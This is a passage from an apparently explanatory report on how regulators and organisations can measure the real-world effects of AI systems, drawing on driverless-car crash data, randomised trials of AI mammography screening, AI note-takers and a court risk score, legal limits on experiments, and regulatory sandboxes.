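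Linking hospital records to a list of chatbot users can reveal an excess of harm, but the records by themselves can't separate the chatbot's effect from self-selection. Suppose that 500 in a million people would delay treatment for a heart attack without the chatbot, but 600 in a million users delay it. Chance alone would seldom move the count by more than about 45, so the linked records would show a difference. But if users were already 20% more likely than other people to delay treatment, this would explain the whole excess.

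Records can also fail to show who was exposed to an AI system. Hospital records may include every diagnosis without noting whether the radiologist used one or followed its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has recognised that testing before release is not enough. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use and how to detect declines.

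### What American law requires of driverless cars

Driverless cars should be one of the easier cases, because crashes are hard to overlook and companies must report them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required these reports by order since 2021. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains the current rules, which took effect in June 2025, and the agency's request for permission to extend them for three years.

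NHTSA requires companies to report a crash involving a driverless system within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, the car struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something. Earlier versions of the requirements covered every crash and gave companies one day to report the most serious. NHTSA says its investigators often did not follow up for several days anyway, and estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting instead of 31,319.

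The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving one of these systems merely because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change and argues that the government should strengthen the programme.

The lighter rules probably lose little information about serious crashes of driverless cars, but they make trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could come entirely from the new thresholds. An older gap is that a company's duty to report begins only when it receives notice of a crash, so a carmaker that collects little data from its vehicles will learn of and report fewer crashes than one that monitors them closely. This matters most for driver-assistance systems in privately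 owned cars.

The largest gap is that the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Waymo, the biggest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or nothing. Outsiders can therefore calculate crash rates only for the companies that volunteer their mileage.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison, and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. It started with 1,692 reports filed under the order up to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the system engaged. The researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it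 to the police. This was necessary because human drivers' crashes appear in official data only if somebody tells the police, while companies had to report even scratches.

The comparison counted the 22% of crashes that were judged to be, or possibly be, serious enough to include. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

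Judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo, so their judgements are unlikely to have created its advantage.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 crashes instead of 58). Both figures depend on Waymo's estimate of how often humans crash. The table compares Waymo's estimates with those of the IIHS researchers.

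| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Waymo's cars, according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

Part of the gap comes from crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police data, so it divides the human rate by 0.68. This raises the rate by 47%, which is enough to explain nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

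In San Francisco, the same adjustment would raise the rate only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo uses county figures and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle because crowded central districts have more crashes, but it makes much of the 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen.

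With the IIHS researchers' lower human rates, Waymo's injury rate would still be 47% to 63% lower than the human rate in the four cities. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that might never have been reported to the police. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on these streets, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

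Both comparisons could miss some harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a driverless car and falls under a lorry, for example, Waymo would not count the crash. Waymo also records an injury's severity as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time, so its latest count of serious injuries may be slightly too low.

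Injury rates also favor cars that travel empty, because they have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. Having no occupants is a real safety gain if the car would have been on the road anyway. If a taxi service adds empty journeys between passengers, the better measure would be injuries per mile that passengers travel, but Waymo does not publish the mileage needed to calculate it.

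### Deaths, roads and cities

Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers are involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 over that distance. If Waymo were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, it would still have none about a third of the time. The upper 95% limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 3 divided by 50 million miles, or 0.06 per million, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo's record on nonfatal crashes makes a rate that high unlikely, but it cannot exclude a rare failure that is usually fatal.

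Waymo also chose where its cars would drive. During the IIHS study period, they did not use motorways without a safety driver, so the researchers removed motorways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-recorded crashes, from the human figures. Even on the remaining roads, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes. The mileage data needed to adjust for this does not exist. Crashes on slow roads tend to be less severe, so some of Waymo's advantage on injuries may come from its routes.

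Waymo's main cities get little snow, so a regulator in Minneapolis would learn little from them about winter driving. Waymo can also wait to enter a city until its cars are ready, which is sensible but makes its existing cities a favourable sample. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

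The results may not apply to other companies either. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 crashes in driverless operation that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly serious enough to report to the police. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no usable mileage data. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. A regulator who looked only at companies with a calculable crash rate would have left Cruise out.

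Finally, the average human driver may be the wrong comparison. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, while a Waymo trip may replace a ride with a sober professional, a bus journey or a walk. Waymo says no public data on crashes and mileage exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A city deciding whether to license driverless taxis would have good reason to ask the ride-hailing companies for those figures.

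### When to pause a system

Regulators will often suspect a harm long before anyone can prove it. Suppose the chance that the suspicion is correct is $q$. If it is correct, the system causes $h$ serious harms a month. Whether or not it is correct, the system prevents $b$ equally serious harms a month that people would suffer without it. Pausing the system then reduces the expected number of harms if

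$$q\,h>b$$

If the health chatbot is preventing 2 deaths a month but is suspected of causing 10, a pause is worthwhile once the suspicion is more than 20% likely to be correct. If it is preventing 8, the threshold is 80%. Neither threshold depends on the 95% standard that researchers use for statistical significance. The number of deaths prevented, $b$, is also hard to estimate because it depends on what people would do without the system.

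Pausing a system on weak evidence is most justified when the harm is irreversible and falls on people who did not choose the system. Waiting for proof of a rare harm means waiting until more people are harmed. Companies usually hold the data that could show whether the system is causing the harm, and they have less reason to release it quickly if the system stays on sale in the meantime. If a company withholds data, even less evidence should be needed for a pause. California suspended Cruise's permits after a crash in October 2023 partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented information about its cars' safety.

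However, any system with millions of users will have some who come to harm for unrelated reasons, so a few distressing cases can make a safe system look dangerous. Pausing a system also sends people back to the alternative. If human drivers covered the miles that Waymo's cars now drive, there would be about 28 more crashes for every 10 million miles, based on the IIHS researchers' rates. Companies might also report fewer borderline incidents if each report could trigger a pause. And once nobody is using the system, evidence about its effects stops accumulating.

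Legal tests still require judgement. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that cause people to make harmful decisions "they would not have otherwise taken". As benmtappin points out, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify the alternative to compare against. Regulators could compare a chatbot with no AI at all, with a less manipulative version of it, or with whatever else the user would have read or heard, and might reach a different verdict with each comparison.

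Narrow, temporary measures should require less evidence than broad or lasting ones. A few well-documented severe cases, with a plausible explanation of how the system caused them, should be enough to pause the feature involved or stop offering it to the group at risk. On that basis, a regulator might suspend a companion chatbot's late-night conversations with children, or driverless taxis in one city after a crash that suggests a software fault. Permanently withdrawing the whole system should require a credible comparison with what its users would otherwise do.

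Regulators should decide in advance which events would trigger a pause, since it is hard to set a fair threshold in the week after a death. The UK government similarly advises identifying risks and possible unintended consequences before an AI system goes into use, and continuing to evaluate it after full roll-out. Regulators should also say what evidence would end the pause and who must produce it. For a driverless taxi company, the evidence could include its mileage, the recordings of the crash and a test of the corrected software.

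## When randomised rollout is feasible

A randomised rollout uses chance to determine who gets a system, or who gets it first. This should be easier with AI than with most things governments pay for. The UK government argues in its evaluation guidance that because departments deliver AI systems digitally, they can often control who uses one and when, which is much harder with new infrastructure. It asks evaluators to look for a workable experiment first, and to rule experiments out only if they are not feasible or appropriate.

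According to the guidance, the feasibility of randomised rollout depends on a well-defined population and outcomes, a stable system and a large enough sample. The guidance recommends ethical review. Evaluators also need control over access and the legal authority to use that control.

### Testing the conditions on an example

The benefits office easily meets some of these conditions. It controls access to its AI drafting tool because it issues the accounts. A health ministry that wants to study a free public chatbot cannot control access, so it would have to use an encouragement design. Sometimes another party controls access, as when Waymo decides which streets its cars drive on.

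The office also has a defined population, since its payroll lists everyone who could use the tool. A public website such as Symptomate has no list of its future visitors. Its operator could randomly assign each browser to one version, but a person who came back on another device might see the other version. The operator also could not follow up visitors who left no contact details.

Whether the drafting tool stays the same throughout a trial depends on the supplier. If the supplier rebuilds it halfway through a six-month trial, the result averages the effects of two versions, and the office may have too little data on either to tell which one worked.

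The outcome must be measurable in the same way for both groups. Cases closed per week would work, because the office's case system logs every closed case, whoever handled it. Users' estimates of the time they saved would not work, because the comparison group has no time savings to estimate.

The number of participants is where a single office is likely to fail. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

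$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 cases a week. Detecting an offer effect of 0.7 cases then takes about 816 caseworkers in each group. An office with 200 caseworkers could reliably detect only a gain of 2 cases, which is implausibly large for an offer that many people ignore.

If caseworkers' output before the trial has a correlation of 0.8 with their output during it, adjusting for the earlier output multiplies the required number of people by $1-0.8^2$, or 0.36. The office would then need about 294 people in each group. That is still too many for one office, but several offices could run the trial together.

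An employer can normally decide which staff get which software, so it seldom lacks the legal authority to randomise a rollout. A regulator that wanted to make a random half of all benefits offices use the tool would need a law allowing it to treat offices differently.

The ethical case for randomising is strongest when nobody knows whether the tool helps, or when there are too few licences for everyone. It is weakest when there is already good evidence that one group will do worse. For the drafting tool, the main ethical concern is claimants, who may receive a worse letter and have no say in the trial.

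### Ways of letting chance decide

A lottery works well when more people apply to use an AI system than there are places. The University of California, Los Angeles, used one before buying AI note-taking software, which records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that the university randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or neither, for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2% less). DAX had no significant effect. The doctors used the software in only about a third of visits, so these results measure the effect of being offered it, not of using it in every visit. Because the lottery included both products, the university got evidence on which one to buy as well as whether to buy at all.

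Randomising the order of rollout works well when everyone will eventually receive the system. The evaluators divide people or sites into waves, draw lots for the order, and compare those who have the system with those still waiting. Staff accept this more easily than a permanent comparison group. But the comparison ends when the last wave starts, so the design is better for measuring effects that appear within weeks than those that take years.

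Evaluators can also randomise cases instead of people. The software shows its advice for some patients, applicants or documents and hides it for others, so a few professionals can provide thousands of observations. The results are biased if users' habits change, as with doctors who have a tool for only some of their patients. Wang and Baiocchi find that randomising professionals can measure the benefit of having a tool throughout a hospital more efficiently than their own design, which staggers when use starts and stops. However, randomising professionals cannot separate the effects of first impressions from those of habits.

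Randomising whole sites, a form of cluster randomisation, suits systems with spillovers but needs many sites. Medicare randomised metropolitan areas in its hip and knee reform.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, the largest of three AI trials that met the conditions, randomised cases. Sweden invites all women aged 40 to 74 for regular breast X-rays, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the trial, an AI program called Transpara scored each scan for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans in the top risk band, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back.

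*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a trial that avoided relying on volunteers. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. The screening invitation described the trial, and women could opt out at their appointment. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, 127 (0.2%) did. The hospital's image archive assigned each scan to a group at random after it was taken, so a woman's group could not affect her decision to take part.

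The main worry was that a single reader would miss cancers, so the researchers planned to consider stopping the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Ordinary screening in the region found about 5. They needed 80,000 women to rule out a rate that low with reasonable confidence. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the comparison group. Both groups had a false alarm rate of 1.5%, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

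*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings and tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Finding more cancers at screening is a surrogate outcome, since some would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group.

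The researchers decided beforehand to accept AI screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than the usual method. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit was just under 20%, so the trial met its criterion, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The evidence is stronger that AI saves work without much loss of safety. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of the cancers that appeared by the end of follow-up, against 73.8% without it. The gain held for invasive cancers, so detecting more harmless early growths probably does not explain all of it.

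The trial was possible because the screening programme already invited the whole population, a computer could assign participants, and a cancer registry helped to trace later diagnoses. The researchers used one version of the AI program throughout. The trial took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, so its results may not apply to places with less experienced staff.

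The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to take. If working with the AI made them better at reading scans without it, the comparison group's results improved too, and the trial understates the benefit. If it made them less careful when reading alone, the trial overstates the benefit.

### Note-taking in Wisconsin clinics

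*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system. The trial randomly assigned 66 doctors and other clinicians to receive Abridge, another AI note-taker, in week 1, week 7 or week 13. Clinicians had to be willing to use it, so all were volunteers. Patients could refuse, but only 22 did (99.9% agreed).

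The trial had two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment, both measured with a questionnaire the health system already used. On a five-point scale, burnout fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), which was not statistically significant because the researchers had split the usual 5% threshold between the two outcomes, so each had to reach 2.5%.

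Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (10 to 33 minutes). Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily figures.

By the usual sample-size formula, a two-group trial would need about 83 people per group to detect an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, the size the researchers planned for. They used only 66 people in total, partly because they surveyed each clinician repeatedly. Without the repeated surveys, chance differences between groups would have mattered a great deal, such as the higher initial burnout in the last group to start (2.74 points, against 2.36 and 2.33 in the others).

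The finding on burnout is less secure than the one on time because clinicians rated their own exhaustion, knew whether they had the tool, and had wanted it. The time figures came from the records system. Everyone had the tool from week 13, so the claim that the effects lasted relies on comparisons with earlier weeks rather than with colleagues still waiting for it.

UW Health could run its randomised trial of ambient AI because it held the licences, planned to introduce the tool gradually and collected most of the data anyway. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that UW Health later expanded from 66 licences to more than 600.

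### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

The third trial took place in the criminal court of Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a much simpler system than a chatbot, produces a score meant to inform that decision. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, it uses nine factors to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which led the trial, explains that the factors include criminal history and age but not race or gender.

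From 2017 to 2019, the judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of eligible cases and was free to ignore it. The trial included every eligible defendant, so in practice it depended on the judge's cooperation, not on defendants volunteering. Harvard Law School's *Judging from Empirical Research* discusses who has to agree before such research is possible.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Giving the judge the risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

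A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), asked whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody can see whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned to court. The researchers found no significant improvement. They also concluded that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. This second conclusion depends more on their method, because no case in the trial was decided by the score alone.

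The Wisconsin trial was feasible because the county could supply the score on paper in some cases and withhold it in others without otherwise changing the hearing. The usual weakness of randomising cases is that a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to guess the missing ones, which would shrink the measured effect. Imai and colleagues tested for such carry-over and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it. Raji and Liu's *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate how the design of an experiment can change the estimated effect on decisions. The simulation shows that carry-over could matter, but it doesn't establish that it affected this trial.

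The county ended randomisation before the trial's results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that every eligible defendant in custody would have a score from 3 January 2020. Griffin, Danser and colleagues delivered the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, in January 2024. The randomisation succeeded, but it was of limited use because the findings came four years after the county's decision.

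### Legal limits

A public body may be technically able to randomise but lack the legal power to do so. In December 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a pilot to study the fees that stock exchanges charge and the rebates they pay to attract orders. It planned to lower the cap on fees for 730 stocks, ban rebates for another 730, and leave other stocks as a comparison group, for up to two years. The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe, which run most American exchanges, challenged the pilot in court.

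In June 2020, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the pilot in *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC*. The commission had wanted the pilot to help it find out whether fees or rebates were harmful. The court held that the commission's governing law did not let it impose significant costs on exchanges merely to learn whether there was a problem worth regulating.

The ruling was about the commission's powers, not randomisation itself. The same commission's Regulation SHO pilot had lifted a restriction from some shares, which is a milder step than imposing one. The Penn Program on Regulation lists other pilots that American agencies have run, including randomised audits of trademark registrations. An AI regulator is likewise in a stronger legal position if it randomly relaxes a rule, or randomly chooses which firms to inspect under existing powers. It would probably need explicit permission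 in law to impose a new duty on a random half of firms purely to learn from the results.

European law also limits trials by requiring consent. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 60 lets a company test a system for one of these uses on real people before putting it on the market, if the national authority approves a testing plan. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. The system's decisions must be reversible. The company must obtain and document participants' informed consent beforehand. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data.

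These rules protect people but also reintroduce self-selection. Suppose a company tests a program that scores job applications. Applicants who fear unfair treatment can refuse, and they may be the people the program would treat unfairly. If applicants withdraw after the draw and have their data deleted, the two groups can end up different. The time limit also excludes long-term outcomes, such as how long a new employee stays.

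As an exception, police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. A European copy of the Wisconsin trial therefore could not use this exception if the score could lead to someone staying in jail.

The consent rules apply to testing before a product goes on the market. They would generally not cover a benefits agency that buys a system already on sale and randomly chooses which offices get it first, though data protection law would still apply. Public bodies can therefore randomise the rollout of an approved product more freely than a maker can randomise a test of an unfinished one.

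### Withholding benefits and imposing risks

A deployment that will probably help people can still have a harmful expected effect, which weakens the common ethical objection that randomising denies some people a probable benefit. Suppose doctors think a monitoring app has a 70% chance of preventing 4 emergency admissions a year per 100 patients, and a 30% chance of causing 12 more because patients rely on it and call for help too late. The app will probably help, but the expected result of giving it to everyone at once is 0.8 more admissions a year per 100 patients (0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 4).

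Scarcity also weakens the objection. If UW Health has 22 licences to give out in the first wave, a lottery does not reduce the number of people who benefit, though it may send licences to people who need them less. Evaluators can allow for this by giving patients in greater need a higher chance, say 75% against 25% for the others, and comparing winners with losers within each group. The trial loses some precision, but the patients most likely to benefit mostly get the app.

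When the evidence of benefit is already strong, neither argument holds, and evaluators can defend little more than a rollout in random order with short delays. They should also be ready to end the comparison early.

Imposing a probable risk on people needs a stronger justification, especially when they did not choose to take part in the trial. The Swedish researchers removed the second reader from 92% of the AI group's scans, which could have led to deaths. They justified this by citing earlier studies in which the program did about as well as radiologists, setting a safety limit in advance and checking cancer detection during the trial. A radiologist still read every scan. Evaluators testing a companion chatbot on vulnerable teenagers would struggle to offer equivalent protection.

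Consent requirements also depend on how an organisation labels its work. The Los Angeles trial's registry entry, as copied on Syfrah, describes it as an initiative to improve quality and operations that was "not being done for research purposes". Hospitals often introduce software without asking each doctor or patient, and comparing two groups while doing so adds little risk, so it would be odd to require more consent just because a rollout includes a comparison. But the label alone should not decide whether consent is needed, because a wrong note can harm a patient whatever the hospital calls the trial.

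### Trials that outlast the product

A trial of an AI system can be out of date before it ends. A METR post describes a trial, run with the research group Active Site, that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for eight weeks of basic biology lab work. AI models had been outperforming experts on biology tests, but the novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the three core tasks. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

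The eight weeks were only a small part of the trial, which took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. According to the post, the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, instead of for every release, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are a good guide to real use. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited.

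This proposal works only if a company can undo its decision. If a trial finds a danger in a model that the company runs on its own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards. It cannot do that for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Even when the company runs the model itself, the proposal allows some extra risk in the months between trials, which is reasonable only if misuse is unlikely in that time.

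Software updates during a trial cause a different problem. Afshar and Baumann say that at UW Health the supplier controlled updates and gave them no notice. Every two weeks, they tested the usage and note-taking figures for sudden changes and investigated any they found. Such monitoring can detect an update that alters how clinicians use the tool, but might miss one that makes notes slightly less accurate.

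The alternative is to fix the version, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. This makes the result clear but dated. The Swedish trial began in April 2021 with version 1.7.0 of its program and published its main result in January 2026. Lång and colleagues planned for this by storing the X-rays so that researchers can run newer versions on them and compare the results with the known diagnoses. This will not show how radiologists would respond to a newer version's advice.

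A reasonable rule is to keep the AI version fixed when the decision is about a particular product in a dangerous use, and to let it change when the decision is whether to subscribe to a service that will keep changing. In both cases, evaluators should record which version each participant had and when.

### When chance cannot decide

If a department has already given a system to everybody who qualifies, it may still be able to use the rule it applied. Suppose a health service offers an AI monitoring app to patients whose risk score is at least 70 out of 100. Patients who score 69 and 70 should be almost the same apart from the app. If $X$ is the score, $c$ the cut-off and $Y$ the outcome, the effect at the cut-off is

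$$\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]$$

When an app goes only to patients whose need score is above a cutoff, regression discontinuity estimates its effect as the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average just below it. This avoids the ethical problem of a lottery because the patients in most need get the app. The method fails if doctors round up the scores of patients they want to help, since patients on the two sides of the cutoff then differ in more than access to the app.

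The method also needs more people than a lottery to be equally precise, about 2.75 times as many if scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is in the middle, and outcomes change steadily with the score. The result describes patients who score near 70, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to offer the app to patients who score 40.

A before-and-after comparison with a comparison group suits a system that some places adopted and others did not. Suppose caseworkers in offices that adopt the drafting tool go from 20 to 23 cases a week, and those in other offices from 18 to 19. The estimated effect is

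$$(23-20)-(19-18)=2 \text{ cases a week}$$

Comparing the offices afterwards would have given 4, and looking only at the adopters' growth would have given 3. The method removes any fixed difference between the two groups. It assumes that without the tool, adopters' output would have grown by 1 case, as the others' did. An evaluator can check whether the two groups' output changed by similar amounts in earlier months, but not whether it would have continued to do so without the tool. Offices that adopt a tool because they have just hired an energetic manager would violate the assumption.

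AI note-taking allows this method to be compared with trials. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI note-taker. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3). The Wisconsin trial's estimate of 22 minutes a day is close, and its range includes 16. The agreement is encouraging, but it does not test the method because the clinicians and the tools differed. Both figures are also for clinicians who wanted the tool. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that the gains were larger in some groups, such as primary care doctors.

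Dropping the comparison group makes the result much weaker. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers a pilot that surveyed clinicians before and after they received an AI note-taker. Its stated limitations are that the pilot could not separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, that participants may have favoured new technology, and that the survey was not anonymous, so some may have wanted to please their managers.

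The best way to compare randomised and non-randomised evaluation is to apply both to the same programme, as the economist Robert LaLonde did in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). A randomised trial had found that an American job programme raised men's yearly earnings by nearly $900. LaLonde replaced the trial's comparison group with men from national surveys and applied the standard corrections, including before-and-after comparisons. Several of the resulting estimates suggested the programme had reduced earnings.

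Better data do not always solve the problem. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined 15 randomised trials of Facebook adverts, using detailed records of what users did. In half of the trials, the non-randomised methods misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of about three. Allcott's non-randomised estimates for the home energy letter described earlier also did worse than trial results from other utilities.

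Cut-off comparisons have matched randomised trials much more closely. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods in 15 studies and found that their results differed by less than 0.01 standard deviations on average, though individual studies varied more, especially small ones. Cut-off comparisons probably do better because the evaluator knows exactly why each person got the programme, whereas a before-and-after comparison has to assume that the unknown reasons do not matter. A department that cannot hold a lottery should therefore consider setting a strict cut-off before the rollout starts.

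The table sets each design against the conditions.

| Design | Control over access | Population | Stability | Outcomes | Numbers | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for scarce places | Evaluator issues the places | List of applicants | Same version, or a log of updates | Same records for winners and losers | Often hundreds of people | Easiest to justify, as places run out anyway |
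| Random order of rollout | Evaluator can start people in waves | Everyone due to get the system | An update changes what later waves receive | Must change before the last wave starts | Dozens may do with repeated measurement | Delays the system but denies it to nobody |
| Randomised cases | Software can show or hide advice case by case | Steady flow of similar cases | Fixed version, or stored cases for retesting | Must belong to a single case | Thousands of cases, few professionals | People affected may need a way to opt out |
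| Randomised sites | Managers can switch on whole sites | List of sites | Same version at every site | Records from sites without the system too | Dozens of sites | Authority over sites, or their agreement |
| Cut-off | Strict rule that staff cannot bend | A score for everyone | Rule and system stay the same | Same records on both sides of the line | About 2.75 times a lottery's | Can favour people in most need |
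| Before and after, with a comparison group | None needed | Adopters and similar non-adopters | No other change that affects only one group | Same measure before and after | Many adopters and non-adopters | Lowest barrier, as it uses existing records |

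## How regulators can obtain the evidence

Most of the designs in the previous section require control over access to the AI system, which regulators seldom have. The supplier controls the product and most of the data, and a hospital or employer decides who uses the product. A regulator can offer firms an incentive to take part in a test, rely on duties that already bind public bodies, or refuse permission until the system has been evaluated. The best-known incentive is the regulatory sandbox.

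### How firms get into a sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, for companies with new financial products. Firms apply, and those the regulator picks launch their products on a limited scale, with fewer rules to follow and advice from the regulator's staff. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, by the law professor Hilary Allen, reviews the decade that followed, in which more than 50 countries set up their own sandboxes.

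Allen points out that a company has no reason to apply if its product already complies with the law or if it thinks the law does not cover it. Regulators then turn down some applicants, often without clear criteria, so few may remain. In October 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited applications for tests in several countries at once. Of the 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to a live test.

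### What ten years of sandboxes have shown

In a favorable 2017 review of its own sandbox, the FCA reported that firms brought products to market faster, found finance more easily and tested more products, and that customers had suitable safeguards. Allen notes that only the safeguards mainly concern the public, and that the FCA judged them suitable partly because it had helped firms design them.

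Economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied whether firms in the UK sandbox raised capital, survived and obtained patents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, participants raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable firms that did not take part.

Comparing similar firms is a form of statistical adjustment, and adjustment left most of the error in the Illinois wellness study. A firm that is about to approach investors has a good reason to apply to a sandbox, and the regulator probably favours applicants with promising products. Allen adds that the economists do not rule out a "stamp of approval" effect, in which admission attracts investors without making the product better.

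Admission to a sandbox may also affect the comparison firms. If it leads an investor to move £1 million from a comparison firm to a sandbox firm, the funding gap between the two grows by £2 million, although the industry has raised no extra money.

The study is still reasonable evidence that sandboxes help the firms in them. But it did not measure what happened to the firms' customers, and the economists warn that their results do not necessarily mean sandboxes make society better off.

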